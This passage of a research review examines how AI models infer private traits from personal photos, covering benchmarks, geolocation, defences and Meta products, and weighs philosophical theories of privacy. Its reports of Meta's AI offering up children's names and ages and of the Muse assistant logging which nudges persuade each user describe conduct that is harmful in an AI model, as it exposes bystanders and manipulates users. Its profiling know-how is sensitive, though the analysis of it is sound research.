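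The best version, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 90.5% and took about 3.5 minutes per person. Fifty educated people who could use search engines scored 75.5% on a sample of the same profiles and took about 11.5 minutes each.

The 90.5% figure probably overstates what the system could do with an ordinary Instagram account. Liu and colleagues asked the volunteers to choose photos that subtly reflected their attributes, checked that the photos matched their answers, and went back to the volunteers when they didn't. Someone who knows that "leadership tendency" is on the list will probably include a photo of themselves giving a speech. Biscuit's owner had no such list in mind when posting sixty photos.

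Some volunteers also protected their privacy by submitting similar public images instead of their own. A nurse might have replaced a photo of her ward with a stock picture of a hospital. A model can identify her job much more easily from a picture that illustrates it than from clues in her own photos.

The 90.5% score includes partial credit for near misses, so it overstates the share of answers that were right. The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the top-scoring model, to judge how close the guesses were for age, region, occupation and personality, so it graded some of its own answers.

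Personality was the weakest result, at 70.2%. The model had to predict each person's Myers-Briggs type (MBTI), one of 16 types made up of four either/or letters. Many psychologists dispute the test, partly because most people fall near the middle of its scales and can get a different type when they retake it. If the judge gave a quarter of a point for each matching letter, guessing each letter at random would score 50% on average. Even a perfect score would only show that the model could predict how someone answers a questionnaire of doubtful value.

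### Photos that nobody chose for the test

Accuracy falls when the data comes straight from people's phones. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026), 465 paid volunteers in the United States installed an app that sent their contacts, calendar, location and ten photos to two openly available models. The models returned five statements about each person. The volunteers rated 48.8% of these accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate.

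This test was harder than the one by Liu and colleagues because nobody picked the photos to fit the answers, although the app did favour photos likely to be revealing, such as screenshots. But it was also easier because the models could choose what to talk about. Nearly a quarter of their statements hedged by referring to the user or someone close to them, which made them hard to get wrong. Photos featured in only 15% of the models' explanations, so the result mostly concerns the other data.

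In one case, the models inferred from photos of a person standing next to a horse that the user probably owned the horse or rode often, but the person was the user's daughter. The same mistake could occur in the pet studies, and a newer model would not necessarily avoid it, because a photo doesn't show whose phone it is on.

Wrong assumptions about income made up a third of the inaccuracies. Income was also GPT-4V's worst category on Reddit, and Liu and colleagues found that models tended to place people in socioeconomic groups above their own. Photos show what people buy and where they go, which is a poor guide to what they earn. HolmesEye's score of 93.6% on income is therefore suspicious. The most likely explanation is that the volunteers had chosen photos that made their income easy to guess.

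Radway and colleagues used models from 2024, but newer ones also struggle with real accounts. When Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the timelines of social-media users in one pass, about 60% of the interests it listed were correct, but it found only 23% of the interests that people had verified. Pets were among the easiest interests to detect.

The most worrying new results concern location. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 525 ordinary outdoor photos from around the world, leaving out famous landmarks and anything that directly stated the place. Google's Gemini 3 Flash located 25.7% of them to within a kilometre and 58.5% to within 25 kilometres, at about 17 cents per photo. Processing all sixty photos on the invented account would cost about $10. Most of the test photos came from public collections that the model may have seen in training, so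 its success rate on new photos could be lower, but a stalker needs to locate only one photo.

As AI models improve, they will probably get better at inferring private facts more than at reading stated ones. *PriMobiBench* (2026), a test on phone screenshots, found that all models were better at spotting private facts stated on the screen than at inferring unstated ones, but that the gap was much smaller for stronger models.

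### How harmless photos add up

Aggregation means combining details that reveal little separately. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* repeats the standard example, in which postcode, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population, though thousands of people typically share any one of them.

Photos can combine in the same way to narrow down who someone is, even when no single photo comes close to identifying them. Suppose four pictures on Biscuit's account reveal the neighbourhood, the dog, a child's sixth birthday and a lanyard from the local hospital. Say that 20,000 people live in the neighbourhood, one in five has a dog, one in 50 has a six-year-old and one in 40 works at the hospital. If these traits are independent, the dog narrows the 20,000 people to 4,000, the birthday to 80 and the lanyard to two.

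Errors also add up. If each of the four inferences has an 80% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all four are right only 41% of the time. If any is wrong, the search ends with the wrong people. More photos can reduce this risk by confirming a clue, for example if the lanyard appears in photos from different months.

Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used without the rest of HolmesEye, scored 62% with five photos per person and 80% with ten. Part of that rise comes from the study's design, because volunteers had spread hints about twelve traits over ten photos, and using only five removed many of them.

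Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MultiPriv*, tested whether models can tell when scattered images and documents concern the same person. They invented 40 people, made ten images for each, and tested more than 50 models. One version of Qwen3-VL, which anyone can download, scored 87%. The researchers had planted faces, names and other identifiers that made the links possible to find, and a real album would contain fewer of them.

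Models are worse at recognising this danger in advance. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* had eight models rate how seriously photos threatened someone's privacy, and even the leading ones underrated the threat when it came from a combination of ordinary details. A phone feature that used such a model to warn people before they post might give no warning about any of the four photos above.

### What the companies forbid

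Radway and colleagues examined Apple's and Google's rules for developers who use their models. Apple's rules for its on-device model did not explicitly prohibit extracting sensitive information about users. Google's rules banned handling personal data "without legally-required consent", which does little to restrain an app whose users have allowed access to their photos. The researchers knew of no Google policy that specifically banned using Gemini to infer private facts, and urged companies to adopt explicit bans.

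Companies also train their models to decline some requests. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), GPT and Gemini models refused more than 90% of requests to compare people's sexual orientation from photos, but they usually complied with requests to edit a photo so that the person would look "gay" or "straight". The training had not removed the stereotypes the models would need to make the comparisons they refused.

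Refusals can also hide what a model is able to do. In the test by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 refused about 45% of the tasks that involved linking information to a person, but 91% of its answers were correct, though the tasks it answered may have been easier than the ones it refused. Qwen3-VL refused about 1%. A profiler can run a model like that on their own computer, where no company can enforce its rules.

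Liu and colleagues point out that stricter training would make models less useful, because a model needs much of the same information to describe a picture as to profile the person who took it. For example, a model that could not recognise the logo in the dormitory would be less helpful to a blind student who wanted to know what was on the wall.

### Hiding clues before posting

The obvious defence is to remove revealing details from a photo. Blurring often ruins the picture, so Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Without Exposing*, replace sensitive areas with plausible alternatives, such as a different face or printed address. Their method balanced privacy and image usability better than earlier ones. But a new face defeats the purpose of a selfie, and users have to know which details are sensitive, when few students would think of a football logo.

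Shi and colleagues found that replacing the location clues in a photo with a consistent set of false ones protected people better than deleting them. In one photo, their tool changed a ship's name, turned the word "Berkeley" into "Sydney" and swapped an American flag for an Australian one. Across the test photos, the share that Gemini 3 Flash placed within a kilometre of the true location fell from 25.7% to 3.8%, or to 9.0% if the attacker could make three guesses. In most cases where the protection still failed, the model detected that the clues conflicted and disregarded the false ones.

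Disguising a location by editing photos is harder when someone posts several of the same place. If the tool makes one picture of the local park look like Sydney and another look like Cape Town, the mismatch exposes both edits. The poster's friends would also see the fake flags and signs, which many people would find a strange thing to accept in exchange for privacy.

In a different approach, *Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes tiny changes to a photo's pixels that leave it looking almost the same but are meant to make a model decline any question about it. The six open models they tested refused 86% of questions on average when the owner could not predict what an attacker would ask, and 95% when the owner knew the exact question.

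The method needs access to a model's internal workings, so it does not directly apply to closed models such as GPT or Gemini. The protection weakened in longer conversations. Adding random noise to a protected photo removed nearly all of the protection, although it also reduced the model's accuracy from 92% to about 80%. Protecting one photo against unpredictable questions took about 46 minutes on a graphics chip. At that rate, the sixty photos on Biscuit's account would take about 46 hours, far longer than profiling the owner.

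All these tools also depend on the person who posts the photo. The man who appears in nine of the sixty pictures cannot apply them to his own face, and they do not protect photos that other people have already copied. Those copies will stay unchanged as the models that can analyze them improve.

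## Uses outside research and their harms

Instagram already stores its users' photos, so it can profile users without copying the photos. Its owner, Meta, now scans posted photos for signs that a user is under age, which is the best-documented use of photo inference outside research. Several other uses are only proposals or demonstrations. In the table below, "documented" means that someone has used the method on real people outside a study, "proposed" that someone has suggested or piloted it, and "feasible" that someone has shown it could be done.

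| Use | Who gains | Who bears the risk | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing teenagers' moods for advertisers | Facebook and its advertisers | Teenagers | Analysis documented, ad targeting disputed |
| Estimating users' ages | Children, and Meta, which has to meet the terms of a legal settlement | Adults and teenagers with a wrong label | Documented |
| Chatbot answers about a user's family | Meta, if people keep asking | Children and other relatives | Documented for one family |
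| Suicide alerts | People who get help in time | People whom an alert exposes or wrongly flags | Documented, mostly from text |
| Personality scores for jobs and careers | Employers and schools | Applicants and pupils | Proposed |
| Personalised scams | Criminals | Anyone with public photos | Feasible |
| Checks on visa applicants' accounts | Governments | Students and travellers | Documented, but not with photo inference |

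### Teenagers' moods

On 1 May 2017 the newspaper The Australian used a leaked document to report on research that Facebook had shared with an advertiser. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook director, wrote in her memoir that the document showed Facebook offering advertisers the chance to target 13- to 17-year-olds, including on Instagram, when they felt "worthless", "insecure" or "stressed".

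Facebook's reply, *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, called the story misleading. It said that Facebook had no tools for targeting people by emotional state, that the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used it to target ads. It described the data as "anonymous and aggregated" but admitted that the research had skipped the company's internal review process.

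That denial covers less than it seems to, because an advertiser can also profit from results about groups. If an analysis showed that teenagers feel worst about their bodies on Sunday evenings, a company selling diet products could buy ads for that time without knowing how any particular teenager felt.

In written answers to US senators, published as *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, Wynn-Williams (2025) alleged that emotional targeting was widespread throughout her years at Meta. She said it drew on posts people had written or deleted, photos they had uploaded, and private conversations. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state* gives an example from her testimony, in which a teenage girl deletes a selfie and advertisers take this as a good moment to sell her a beauty product.

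In her written answers, she cites two pieces of outside evidence, a 2016 marketing study on how brands could "tap into emotions" and a patent application for inferring personality from people's activity on a social network. Neither shows that Facebook sold access to individual unhappy teenagers. She worked on policy rather than advertising, though she spent a lot of time with senior executives. She is the only source for the claim that photos played a part.

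### Guessing who is a child

Meta has been much more open about estimating ages. In *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (May 2026), it announced that it was adding visual analysis to its search for under-age users. According to eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* (2026), the software scans photos and videos already posted for cues such as height and bone structure, and Meta published no accuracy figures with the announcement.

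Meta later corrected the post to say that its AI does not use biometric data or identify anyone, and that it looks for general visual patterns suggesting that someone underage "is in the photo". But the account holder may be someone else, such as a mother who mostly posts pictures of her baby. Meta also uses captions, friendships and login times, which should prevent many mistakes about the account holder's age.

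In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states and several other jurisdictions, which had accused it of designing its apps to hook young people. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI* that the company must strengthen its age checks, submit to regular outside audits and meet goals for how rarely it mistakes minors for adults. She mentions no goal for how rarely it mistakes adults for minors. If there is none, Meta has a reason to set its threshold low and flag more people as minors.

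In a hypothetical example, 500 of 10,000 accounts registered with adult birthdays belong to teenagers. Software that detects teenagers with 90% recall and 95% specificity would flag 450 of the teenagers and 475 of the adults, so just over half of the people it moved into teen accounts would be adults.

Ruchica S (2026), in *Instagram's AI Thinks You're a Teen. How Do You Prove It Wrong?*, confirms that the app can put an account into teen mode even when it lists an adult's birthday. Meta accepts official ID as proof of age and promises to delete it within 30 days. Some people will have to give the company a passport or driving licence to correct a guess it made from their photos. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes age checks, warns that hackers can steal such data once a company has collected it.

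Age estimation can also mistake a child for someone older, which leaves the child unprotected. TikTok's model greatly overestimated the ages of babies and toddlers. Roblox, a gaming site, uses video selfies instead of posted photos, and its safety chief said the estimates are within one or two years of the real age for people between about 5 and 25. Even that margin is too wide to separate a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old, and 13 is the minimum age for an Instagram account.

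The settlement also requires Meta to check the ages of a user's friends when it removes that user for being under 13. Holt (2026) reported in *Meta is expanding AI age detection for Instagram teen accounts* that in November 2026 the company extended its AI age detection further on Instagram and increased its use on Facebook and Threads.

Meta would prefer app stores to verify ages and pass them on. This would reduce the need to guess ages from photos, but Google objects that it would not cover desktop computers or shared family devices.

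### "Who's the child passenger?"

In early September 2026, Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah, posted an Instagram video of herself and one of her two young daughters singing in the car. The video also appeared on Facebook, where Meta's built-in AI suggested that viewers ask, "Who's the child passenger?"

Robins clicked on the suggestion, and the AI named the girl in the video and her sister. Another suggestion led to both children's ages, which the AI took from family birthday posts and birth announcements, including a grandmother's post about a newborn.

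The story spread through news sites and an incident database, but nearly all of the coverage traces back to a video Robins posted on Instagram. Dupré (2026), in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information*, interviewed her and drew on her screenshots. Robins said her own posts on the account had never made her daughters' names public. OECD's *Meta AI Prompts Raise Privacy Concerns After Profiling Children*, an AI-written database entry, adds that the prompts revealed deleted photos, but that detail needs a better source.

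Meta did not dispute the main point. It said it had "missed the mark" and had fixed the issue, according to Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom’s approach to online privacy* (2026).

The AI apparently got the names and ages from relatives' posts, and the video mainly showed that there was a child to ask about. This is another case of aggregation, but here the platform collected the information and offered it to a viewer who might not have thought to ask.

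### Suicide alerts

Facebook began using software in 2017 to find posts, comments and live videos in which someone seemed to be at risk of suicide. The software relies heavily on words, including worried replies from friends such as "Are you ok?" Human reviewers check what it flags and contact the emergency services in urgent cases. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, wrote in November 2018 that the software had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year.

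That figure counts people reached, not lives saved, and a proper test would require data on what happened to them afterwards. Critics also objected that users could not opt out, and that an unexpected police visit can be dangerous for someone in crisis. However, Facebook may have a good idea where a person is when a friend who sees their frightening post might not.

Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, tried something similar in 2014 and withdrew it within days. According to Orrù's *Are Publicly Available (Personal) Data 'up for grabs'*, users of the app, Samaritans Radar, chose which Twitter profiles to monitor, and the app alerted them if any of those people showed signs of suicidal intent. The charity hoped friends would notice cries for help they would otherwise have scrolled past.

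Radar sent its alerts to anyone who signed up, so a bully could receive them as easily as a friend. The people it monitored had not asked to be monitored. Both systems used posts that others could already see, but Radar turned scattered posts into an alert that a particular person was vulnerable at that moment.

Orrù mentions that one such tool, a New Zealand chat service called Live for Tomorrow, was reportedly widely accepted and has since become a way to connect people with helplines. One likely reason for its acceptance is that a chat service can approach the person at risk, while Radar told somebody else about them.

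The question of who gets the alert has come up again with children. In July 2026, Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) announced warnings to parents based on teenagers' conversations with its AI. These warnings are probably useful for most families, but they could make things worse for a teenager whose distress is about their parents.

None of these systems depends mainly on photos, and adding photos would bring in predictions as weak as those that Badian and colleagues obtained.

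### Personality scores for jobs and careers

In 2025 Marius Guenzel and three other finance researchers published a study that used software to score the personalities of about 96,000 MBA graduates from their LinkedIn photos. The scores covered openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, the "Big Five" traits that psychologists commonly use. The scores predicted the rank of a graduate's business school, their pay and their seniority, and were only modestly related to grades and test results. The researchers thought the method could suit hiring, but warned of discrimination and threats to people's autonomy.

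A photo score can predict pay without measuring personality, because employers may pay people with certain kinds of faces more. A recruiter who relied on the score would then repeat that preference, and the score would still look accurate. LinkedIn portraits are also styled, and Kosinski's predictions of political views were much weaker when he controlled people's pose and presentation.

In *Image and metadata-driven personality inference for career recommendation*, Ismail, Alhefeiti and Khalil (2026) analysed the Instagram accounts of 30 high-school students in the United Arab Emirates, with consent. They trained four models to predict Big Five traits from follower counts and similar figures, combined with the colours, textures and contents of the students' images. The best model reached 97% accuracy. The researchers then matched the inferred traits to university subjects, and the recommendations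 agreed with the students' stated preferences 90% of the time.

Thirty accounts are far too few to support a figure like 97%. If that means 29 correct out of 30, the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 83%. Choosing the best of four models also tends to inflate the result.

*From Selfies to Futures*, an account of the project for general readers, reports that follower counts and engagement predicted personality significantly better than visual features did. A pupil whose parents limit phone use would have fewer followers, and software could easily misclassify the pupil as shy.

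The team used questionnaires as the ground truth for both steps, so at best the software could reproduce their answers. Yet the team argues that questionnaires are limited because teenagers may lack the self-awareness to answer them well. A school that can get consent to read a pupil's Instagram account can also ask the pupil what they want to study.

### Fraud, stalking and border checks

Criminals can use people's photos to profile them without their consent. In *From Holiday Snap to Custom Scam in 30 Minutes*, Huq and Sancho describe a tool they built for the security company Trend Micro that turned about 30 public Instagram photos into a scam web page tailored to the person in under half an hour. Two researchers had earlier spent nearly a week making a similar profile, without the web page. In one test, the tool inferred from a woman's photos that she had recovered from breast cancer,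 and ranked that as the best subject for a message to her.

Trend Micro sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to make them sound alarming. The demonstration only produced the material, so it does not show how many people would fall for it. But the claim about time and effort is believable, given how cheaply the models in the previous section profiled people. Personalised fraud based on photos is clearly feasible, though the demonstration is not evidence that anyone has committed it.

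Stalking from photos has happened without AI. In 2019 Japanese media reported that a man accused of attacking a pop singer had found her home partly by studying the reflection of a railway station in her eyes in a selfie. Models that can locate ordinary outdoor photos make the first step of such a search much easier. Face search can help find more photos of the person. Orrù describes how PimEyes and Clearview AI each built a database of images from the internet that can be searched by uploading one photo.

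Clearview's customers include governments, and Ukraine's defence ministry has used it since March 2022. Border authorities also want access to people's accounts. In June 2025 the US State Department told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their social-media profiles public so officers could vet them. In December 2025 US Customs and Border Protection proposed requiring visitors who travel without a visa to list their social-media accounts from the past five years.

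Both steps concern access to accounts, and neither is evidence that officers infer traits from the photos. But software can also read any profile that an officer can view. An applicant whose photos show her at a protest has no practical way to find out whether a person noticed this or software detected it.

### Four kinds of harm

These cases involve four harms: wrong labels, correct labels that expose someone, attempts to steer behaviour, and self-censorship. The evidence is strong only for wrong labels, and it is much better on how often software errs than on how the errors harm people. Meta wrongly places some adults in teen mode but has not published how many. An employer rejecting someone because software labelled them "depressed" is still a hypothetical case.

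Correct labels have exposed real people, including Robins's daughters. The documented harm in that case is their mother's distress, and there is no report of anyone using the answers to harm the girls. Orrù summarises further harms proposed by the philosopher Thomas Ploug, including stigma and "self-stigmatisation", in which people come to see themselves through the label. If software flags someone as prone to depression, they might start treating every bad week as a symptom, even if the flag is wrong. Ploug's argument is plausible, but the effect has not been measured.

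Steering people's choices is the use with the best experimental evidence, though the experiment did not use photos. In 2017 Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues reported on Facebook advertising campaigns that reached about 3.5 million people. Ads matched to a personality trait inferred from people's "likes" produced up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ads. Other researchers objected that Facebook's system chose who saw each ad, so the groups may have differed in more than personality. Personality scores from photos would probably work less well, because they seem to be less accurate.

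Companies are now building assistants that learn about their users. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analysed the internal instructions of Muse, a personal assistant that Meta launched in September 2026 and that can connect to a user's email and Instagram. Every hour, Muse updates its notes on users and the people they mention, including people who don't use it. It also records which prompts work on each user, and the instructions include the example "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM."

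Meta did not dispute the findings. It said that users control what Muse remembers and that the data do not go to its advertising system. Meta's agents also pool lessons, with names removed, about things like when nudges are most persuasive. Meta is therefore well placed to know how much the nudges change what people do, while outsiders have only the instructions.

Self-censorship is the harm with the least evidence. Robins told Marketplace that the episode had made her rethink what she posts and how. The students whom the State Department told to make their accounts public had an obvious motive to delete things first, but that doesn't show that they did. Self-censorship is hard to measure because no one can count the photos that people decide not to post. A platform could instead show a random half of its users what its software had inferred about them, then compare how much each half posted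 over the following months.

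## Whether inferring facts from public photos violates privacy

An employer who rejects an applicant because software labelled her "depressed" has harmed her. Philosophers disagree about whether the employer had already wronged her by running the software on her photos, before anyone acted on the label. One view is that by posting the photos publicly, she gave up her privacy over them and anything they reveal. Samaritans took this view when it launched Radar, its suicide-alert app. Its launch material described all the data as public, "so user privacy is not an issue" (quoted in Rumbold and Wilson, 2018, *Privacy Rights and Public Information*). Within a couple of days, members of the public had started a petition on the grounds that the app breached people's privacy.

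### Control, access and context

According to control theories, people have privacy over a fact as long as they decide who learns it. Munch's doctoral thesis, *Don't Look* (2021), describes a well-known objection by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Suppose a neighbour acquires an X-ray device that can see into your safe. You no longer control whether the neighbour sees the contents, but you don't seem to have lost your privacy before they switch the device on.

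Access theories avoid this problem because they hold that people lose privacy only when someone actually finds something out. In Munch's example from *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, someone who reads a diary diminishes the writer's privacy by learning facts about the writer from it.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a third theory, contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where people shared it. Those norms depend on the kind of information, who it is about, who sends and receives it, and the terms on which they share it. A family doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's depression but may not tell the patient's landlord. Nissenbaum argues that such norms still apply to what people do in public.

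Control and access theories of privacy disagree about the sixty photos that Biscuit's owner has posted. The owner chose to post them and can delete them, but cannot control what software infers from them. On a strict control theory, the owner has therefore already lost privacy over every trait that any existing model could infer, even if nobody ever runs one on the photos. On an access theory, the owner loses privacy about a trait only when somebody learns it. If a company's software writes "depressed" in a file that nobody opens, it is doubtful that anyone has learned it.

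For Nissenbaum, the recipient matters more. It is normal on Instagram for friends to look through someone's photos and guess that the person is happy, but not for an insurer to buy that guess. Orrù sees a strength in having one general test for new uses of data, but reports criticisms that the theory derives what people should do from what they already do and assumes that they agree on the norms. That agreement is lacking on Instagram, where a teenager, an advertiser and a researcher may have different ideas of what a public profile is for.

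A person can also lose privacy without having a right violated. Biscuit's owner gave up some privacy by posting a public photo that showed their sofa, but nobody wronged them.

### The Inference Principle

*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) defends the most permissive position, the Inference Principle. Under this principle, anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Mainz accepts for the sake of argument that such a right exists, and he doesn't choose between control and access theories.

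In his first example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis in his living room, and sends pictures of himself connected to the machine. Smith doesn't know that people on dialysis have dysfunctional kidneys, and he doesn't want Tom to know that his kidneys are failing. Tom works it out anyway. The argument that Tom has done nothing wrong runs roughly like this:

1. Tom learned legitimately that Smith is on dialysis, because Smith told him.
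2. Tom learned legitimately that people on dialysis have dysfunctional kidneys, because he read it in a textbook.
3. Putting the two facts together is not a wrong in itself.
4. Whatever arises from an unobjectionable situation by unobjectionable steps is itself unobjectionable.
5. Tom has therefore not violated Smith's right to privacy.

The second example is closer to photo profiling. Jones often tells his neighbour Tim technical details about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on publicly available data and discovers that people who own that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. He then has his computer calculate how Jones is likely to vote. Jones always votes Republican, wants to keep this from Tim, and has no idea that it can be inferred from his truck. Mainz concludes that Tim hasn't violated Jones's privacy either.

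The fourth step resembles Robert Nozick's theory of justice, as Mainz points out. Nozick held that a distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just one by just means, however unequal the result. Whether a distribution is just therefore depends on its history. Mainz thinks the same is true of inferences, so asking Jones whether he minds doesn't settle whether Tim did wrong.

Critics of Nozick reply that much of the world's property changed hands unjustly in the past, and Nozick accepted that this may call for redistribution or compensation. Mainz similarly concedes that companies and governments may have obtained much of their data illegitimately. His principle doesn't address inferences from such data, but he is willing to grant that they are illegitimate too. He also suggests that the principle wouldn't protect Tom if he had coaxed the facts out of Smith, knowing what Smith didn't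 know.

This is a big concession, because Mainz never takes a position on what makes obtaining information legitimate. Peng, Chi and Luo apparently collected their users' posts without asking anyone. If that was illegitimate, the Inference Principle doesn't apply to the labels they assigned. Someone who thinks the right to privacy covers public posts could accept the principle and still object to most photo profiling.

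### Thoughts and programs

Mainz gives two reasons for the third step. First, he finds it implausible that merely having a thought can violate someone's rights. On this view, a racist thought violates nobody's rights until it leads to discrimination. Second, he follows Thomson, who argued that people can violate your right to privacy by looking at you or listening to you, but not by "simply knowing something" about you.

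Both reasons work well for Tom, who can hardly help drawing the conclusion, but less well for Tim, who gathered data, trained a model and used it to infer something about Jones. Mainz thinks the truck example is less open to objection because the inference doesn't happen in anyone's mind. But that makes the inference look less like a thought and more like an action, and Thomson's remark leaves open that some ways of finding things out are wrong. Pointing an X-ray device at a safe is one of them, and using a model to infer facts about a neighbour might be another. Nozick's rule can't settle whether it is, because the rule applies only once we know that every step was just.

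Munch takes the comparison with the X-ray device seriously. He argues that we should ask why privacy violations are bad, then check whether the same reasons apply when someone learns only that a fact is very probable. He finds that the reasons given by the most influential theories sometimes do apply.

Mainz also relies on the idea that information is "closed under entailment", meaning that anyone who has some facts also has whatever follows from them. If so, he argues, waiving your right over the facts also waives your right over the conclusions. But agreeing to something doesn't mean agreeing to everything that follows from it. Someone who agrees to go to a party has not agreed to meet an ex-husband who turns out to be there. Dark photos also don't entail depression, but only make it slightly more probable when a profiler combines them with data from other people.

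### Annabel and Sherlock Holmes

Rumbold and Wilson hold that nobody can waive a right by accident. Thomson thought that someone who absent-mindedly leaves a picture where a visitor can hardly avoid seeing it has waived their right to keep it private. Rumbold and Wilson answer that a driver who leaves the keys in the car has not given the car away. On their view, the right to privacy also covers facts inferred from what people have published, if they didn't know anyone could infer those facts and would not otherwise have released them. One of their examples is a school photograph from which a viewer might tell how happy the pupil was at the time.

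The main example is Annabel, a famous actress who hides a rare genetic disorder. She donates her DNA to research and agrees to have it posted online with her name, unaware that a specialist could detect the disorder from it. Brian, a researcher, detects it and tells the newspapers. Most people would agree that he wrongs her. But he both infers the disorder and publicizes it, and the Inference Principle concerns only the inference.

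Rumbold and Wilson isolate the inference with a second example, in which Annabel chats to Sherlock Holmes at a party and he deduces the disorder from her stories. They accept that Holmes infringes her privacy if he makes any effort to work it out, even if he tells nobody. This is a much less obvious verdict, and they admit that it is surprising. They soften it in several ways:

- People who cannot help drawing a conclusion do nothing wrong, just as visitors can't avoid seeing a picture in front of them.
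- The duty covers only facts that someone has reason to think the person wants to keep private.
- An infringement can be justified overall, for example when a detective looks into a suspect's private life.

Mainz develops the point about Holmes using the truck example. Suppose Tim already knows how truck owners vote before Jones moves in, and knows that if he learns Jones drives a truck, he won't be able to stop himself inferring how Jones votes. He could avoid the inference by not finding out what Jones drives. Mainz argues that, on Rumbold and Wilson's view, Tim should therefore look away when Jones comes home and put his fingers in his ears when Jones talks about his truck. If Tim lacked the logical skill to make the inference, the view would even give him some duty not to take a logic course.

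This is a good objection to a duty that governs people's minds, but it has little force against one that governs software, because a company can avoid inferring depression from colour tones by not running a depression classifier. Inferences are harder to avoid with general-purpose models, which may guess someone's gender while doing something else, such as writing a caption. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which proposes duties to track what AI agents infer, concedes that those duties assume inferences are explicit enough to find.

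### Waiving what you cannot foresee

Mainz has another reply to the claim that nobody waives a right by accident. On some theories, consent is an act of communication, so people can consent without meaning to if their behaviour conveys consent. He adds that many people now know companies make inferences from what they share online, and that some of these people should have been more careful.

The communication theory doesn't help him much with photos. A picture captioned "Biscuit is four today" conveys something like "look at my dog", and no ordinary viewer would take it as permission to assess the owner's mental health. Orrù similarly distinguishes the data people post from the information they mean to convey. For example, someone who writes that they feel happy today is not trying to tell people that they are probably not depressed.

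People can also lose a right through carelessness without waiving it. A couple who shout at each other beside an open window can't complain much if the neighbours hear. But carelessness requires a risk that the person could have noticed. Biscuit's owner may know that companies profile users and still have no reason to suspect that the brightness of a photo matters. Someone who posted the same photo in 2012 could not have known that a stranger would one day be able to ask a vision-language model about it.

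It is harder to say where foreseeable inferences end. Orrù describes a legal argument by Stephan Schindler and Gerrit Hornung that if extracting biometric data from portraits takes a special technical process, the people in them probably didn't mean to publish that data. Orrù asks which processes would count as special, and whether any use of AI would. A test based on what an attentive human viewer could notice would be easier to apply, although it would allow anything an unusually clever viewer could deduce.

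People who posted nothing have an even stronger case for objecting. But Mainz doesn't think Facebook violates the privacy of someone without a profile by inferring their political views from those of their friends, because we all constantly draw conclusions about people from the company they keep. If there is a violation, he suggests, it lies in how Facebook learned who the friends were, for instance by persuading users to upload their phone contacts.

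The man who appears in nine of Biscuit's owner's photos is in much the same position. Radway and colleagues found that the statements AI models made from phone data were often about people close to the phone's owner, and that some included speculation about diagnoses and medication. Mainz is right that guessing about a friend's friend is normal, but his reply shows only that a person may make such a guess in passing. We have no everyday practice for a friend's phone making such guesses about everyone in the photo library.

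### Four test cases

| | On Mainz's principle | On Rumbold and Wilson's view | On contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog visible in a photo | No violation | No violation, since the owner meant to show it | No violation among viewers of the profile |
| Gender that someone has not disclosed | No violation if the profiler got the photos legitimately | Violation if the profiler has reason to think the person wants it private | Depends on who learns it and why |
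| Depression, from colour tones | No violation if the profiler got the photos legitimately | Violation | Violation if, say, an employer receives it |
| A false inference | Outside the argument, which assumes correct inferences | Unclear | Depends on who receives it and why |

Learning from a public photo that someone has a dog does not violate their privacy, even if the viewer is a landlord who has banned pets. The owner may regret posting the photo, but they meant people to see the dog. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity might still give some grounds to object if the landlord routinely searched tenants' profiles.

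Suppose Biscuit's owner is non-binary and hasn't said so on Instagram, but overlooked a small "they/them" badge on a coat in one photo. On Rumbold and Wilson's view, a friend who happens to read the badge does nothing wrong, but a company that searches every photo for such clues probably acts wrongly, because it has reason to think that some people want to keep their gender private. Mainz would see no privacy violation in either case, if the company obtained the photos legitimately.

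Rumbold and Wilson recognise that their test is awkward for minorities. Most people don't hide their gender, so a profiler could claim it had no reason to expect that a particular user would. Rumbold and Wilson discuss an Orthodox Jewish woman in an English village who is photographed in her garden with her hair down. Her neighbour shares the picture without knowing that she would consider it private. Their answer is that people should consider how likely it is that someone belongs to a minority with different norms. A villager may have no idea, but a company that labels a million users can be sure that some of them are hiding their gender, even if it doesn't know which.

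Contextual integrity also applies to facts that people aren't hiding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* discusses a woman who gives her name and address for a loan. The lender's AI agent then infers that she is a woman in a small town. She probably doesn't mind people knowing either fact. The complaint is that the agent created information that she couldn't refuse to give and that isn't obviously needed to service a loan.

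Depression should be the hardest case for Mainz, because people don't expect the colours of their photos to reveal an illness. Rumbold and Wilson think detecting flu from tweets may be permissible, since flu carries no stigma and the users were already tweeting about their symptoms. They think detecting suicidal thoughts is wrong because most people treat such thoughts as private, and they extend this to severe depression.

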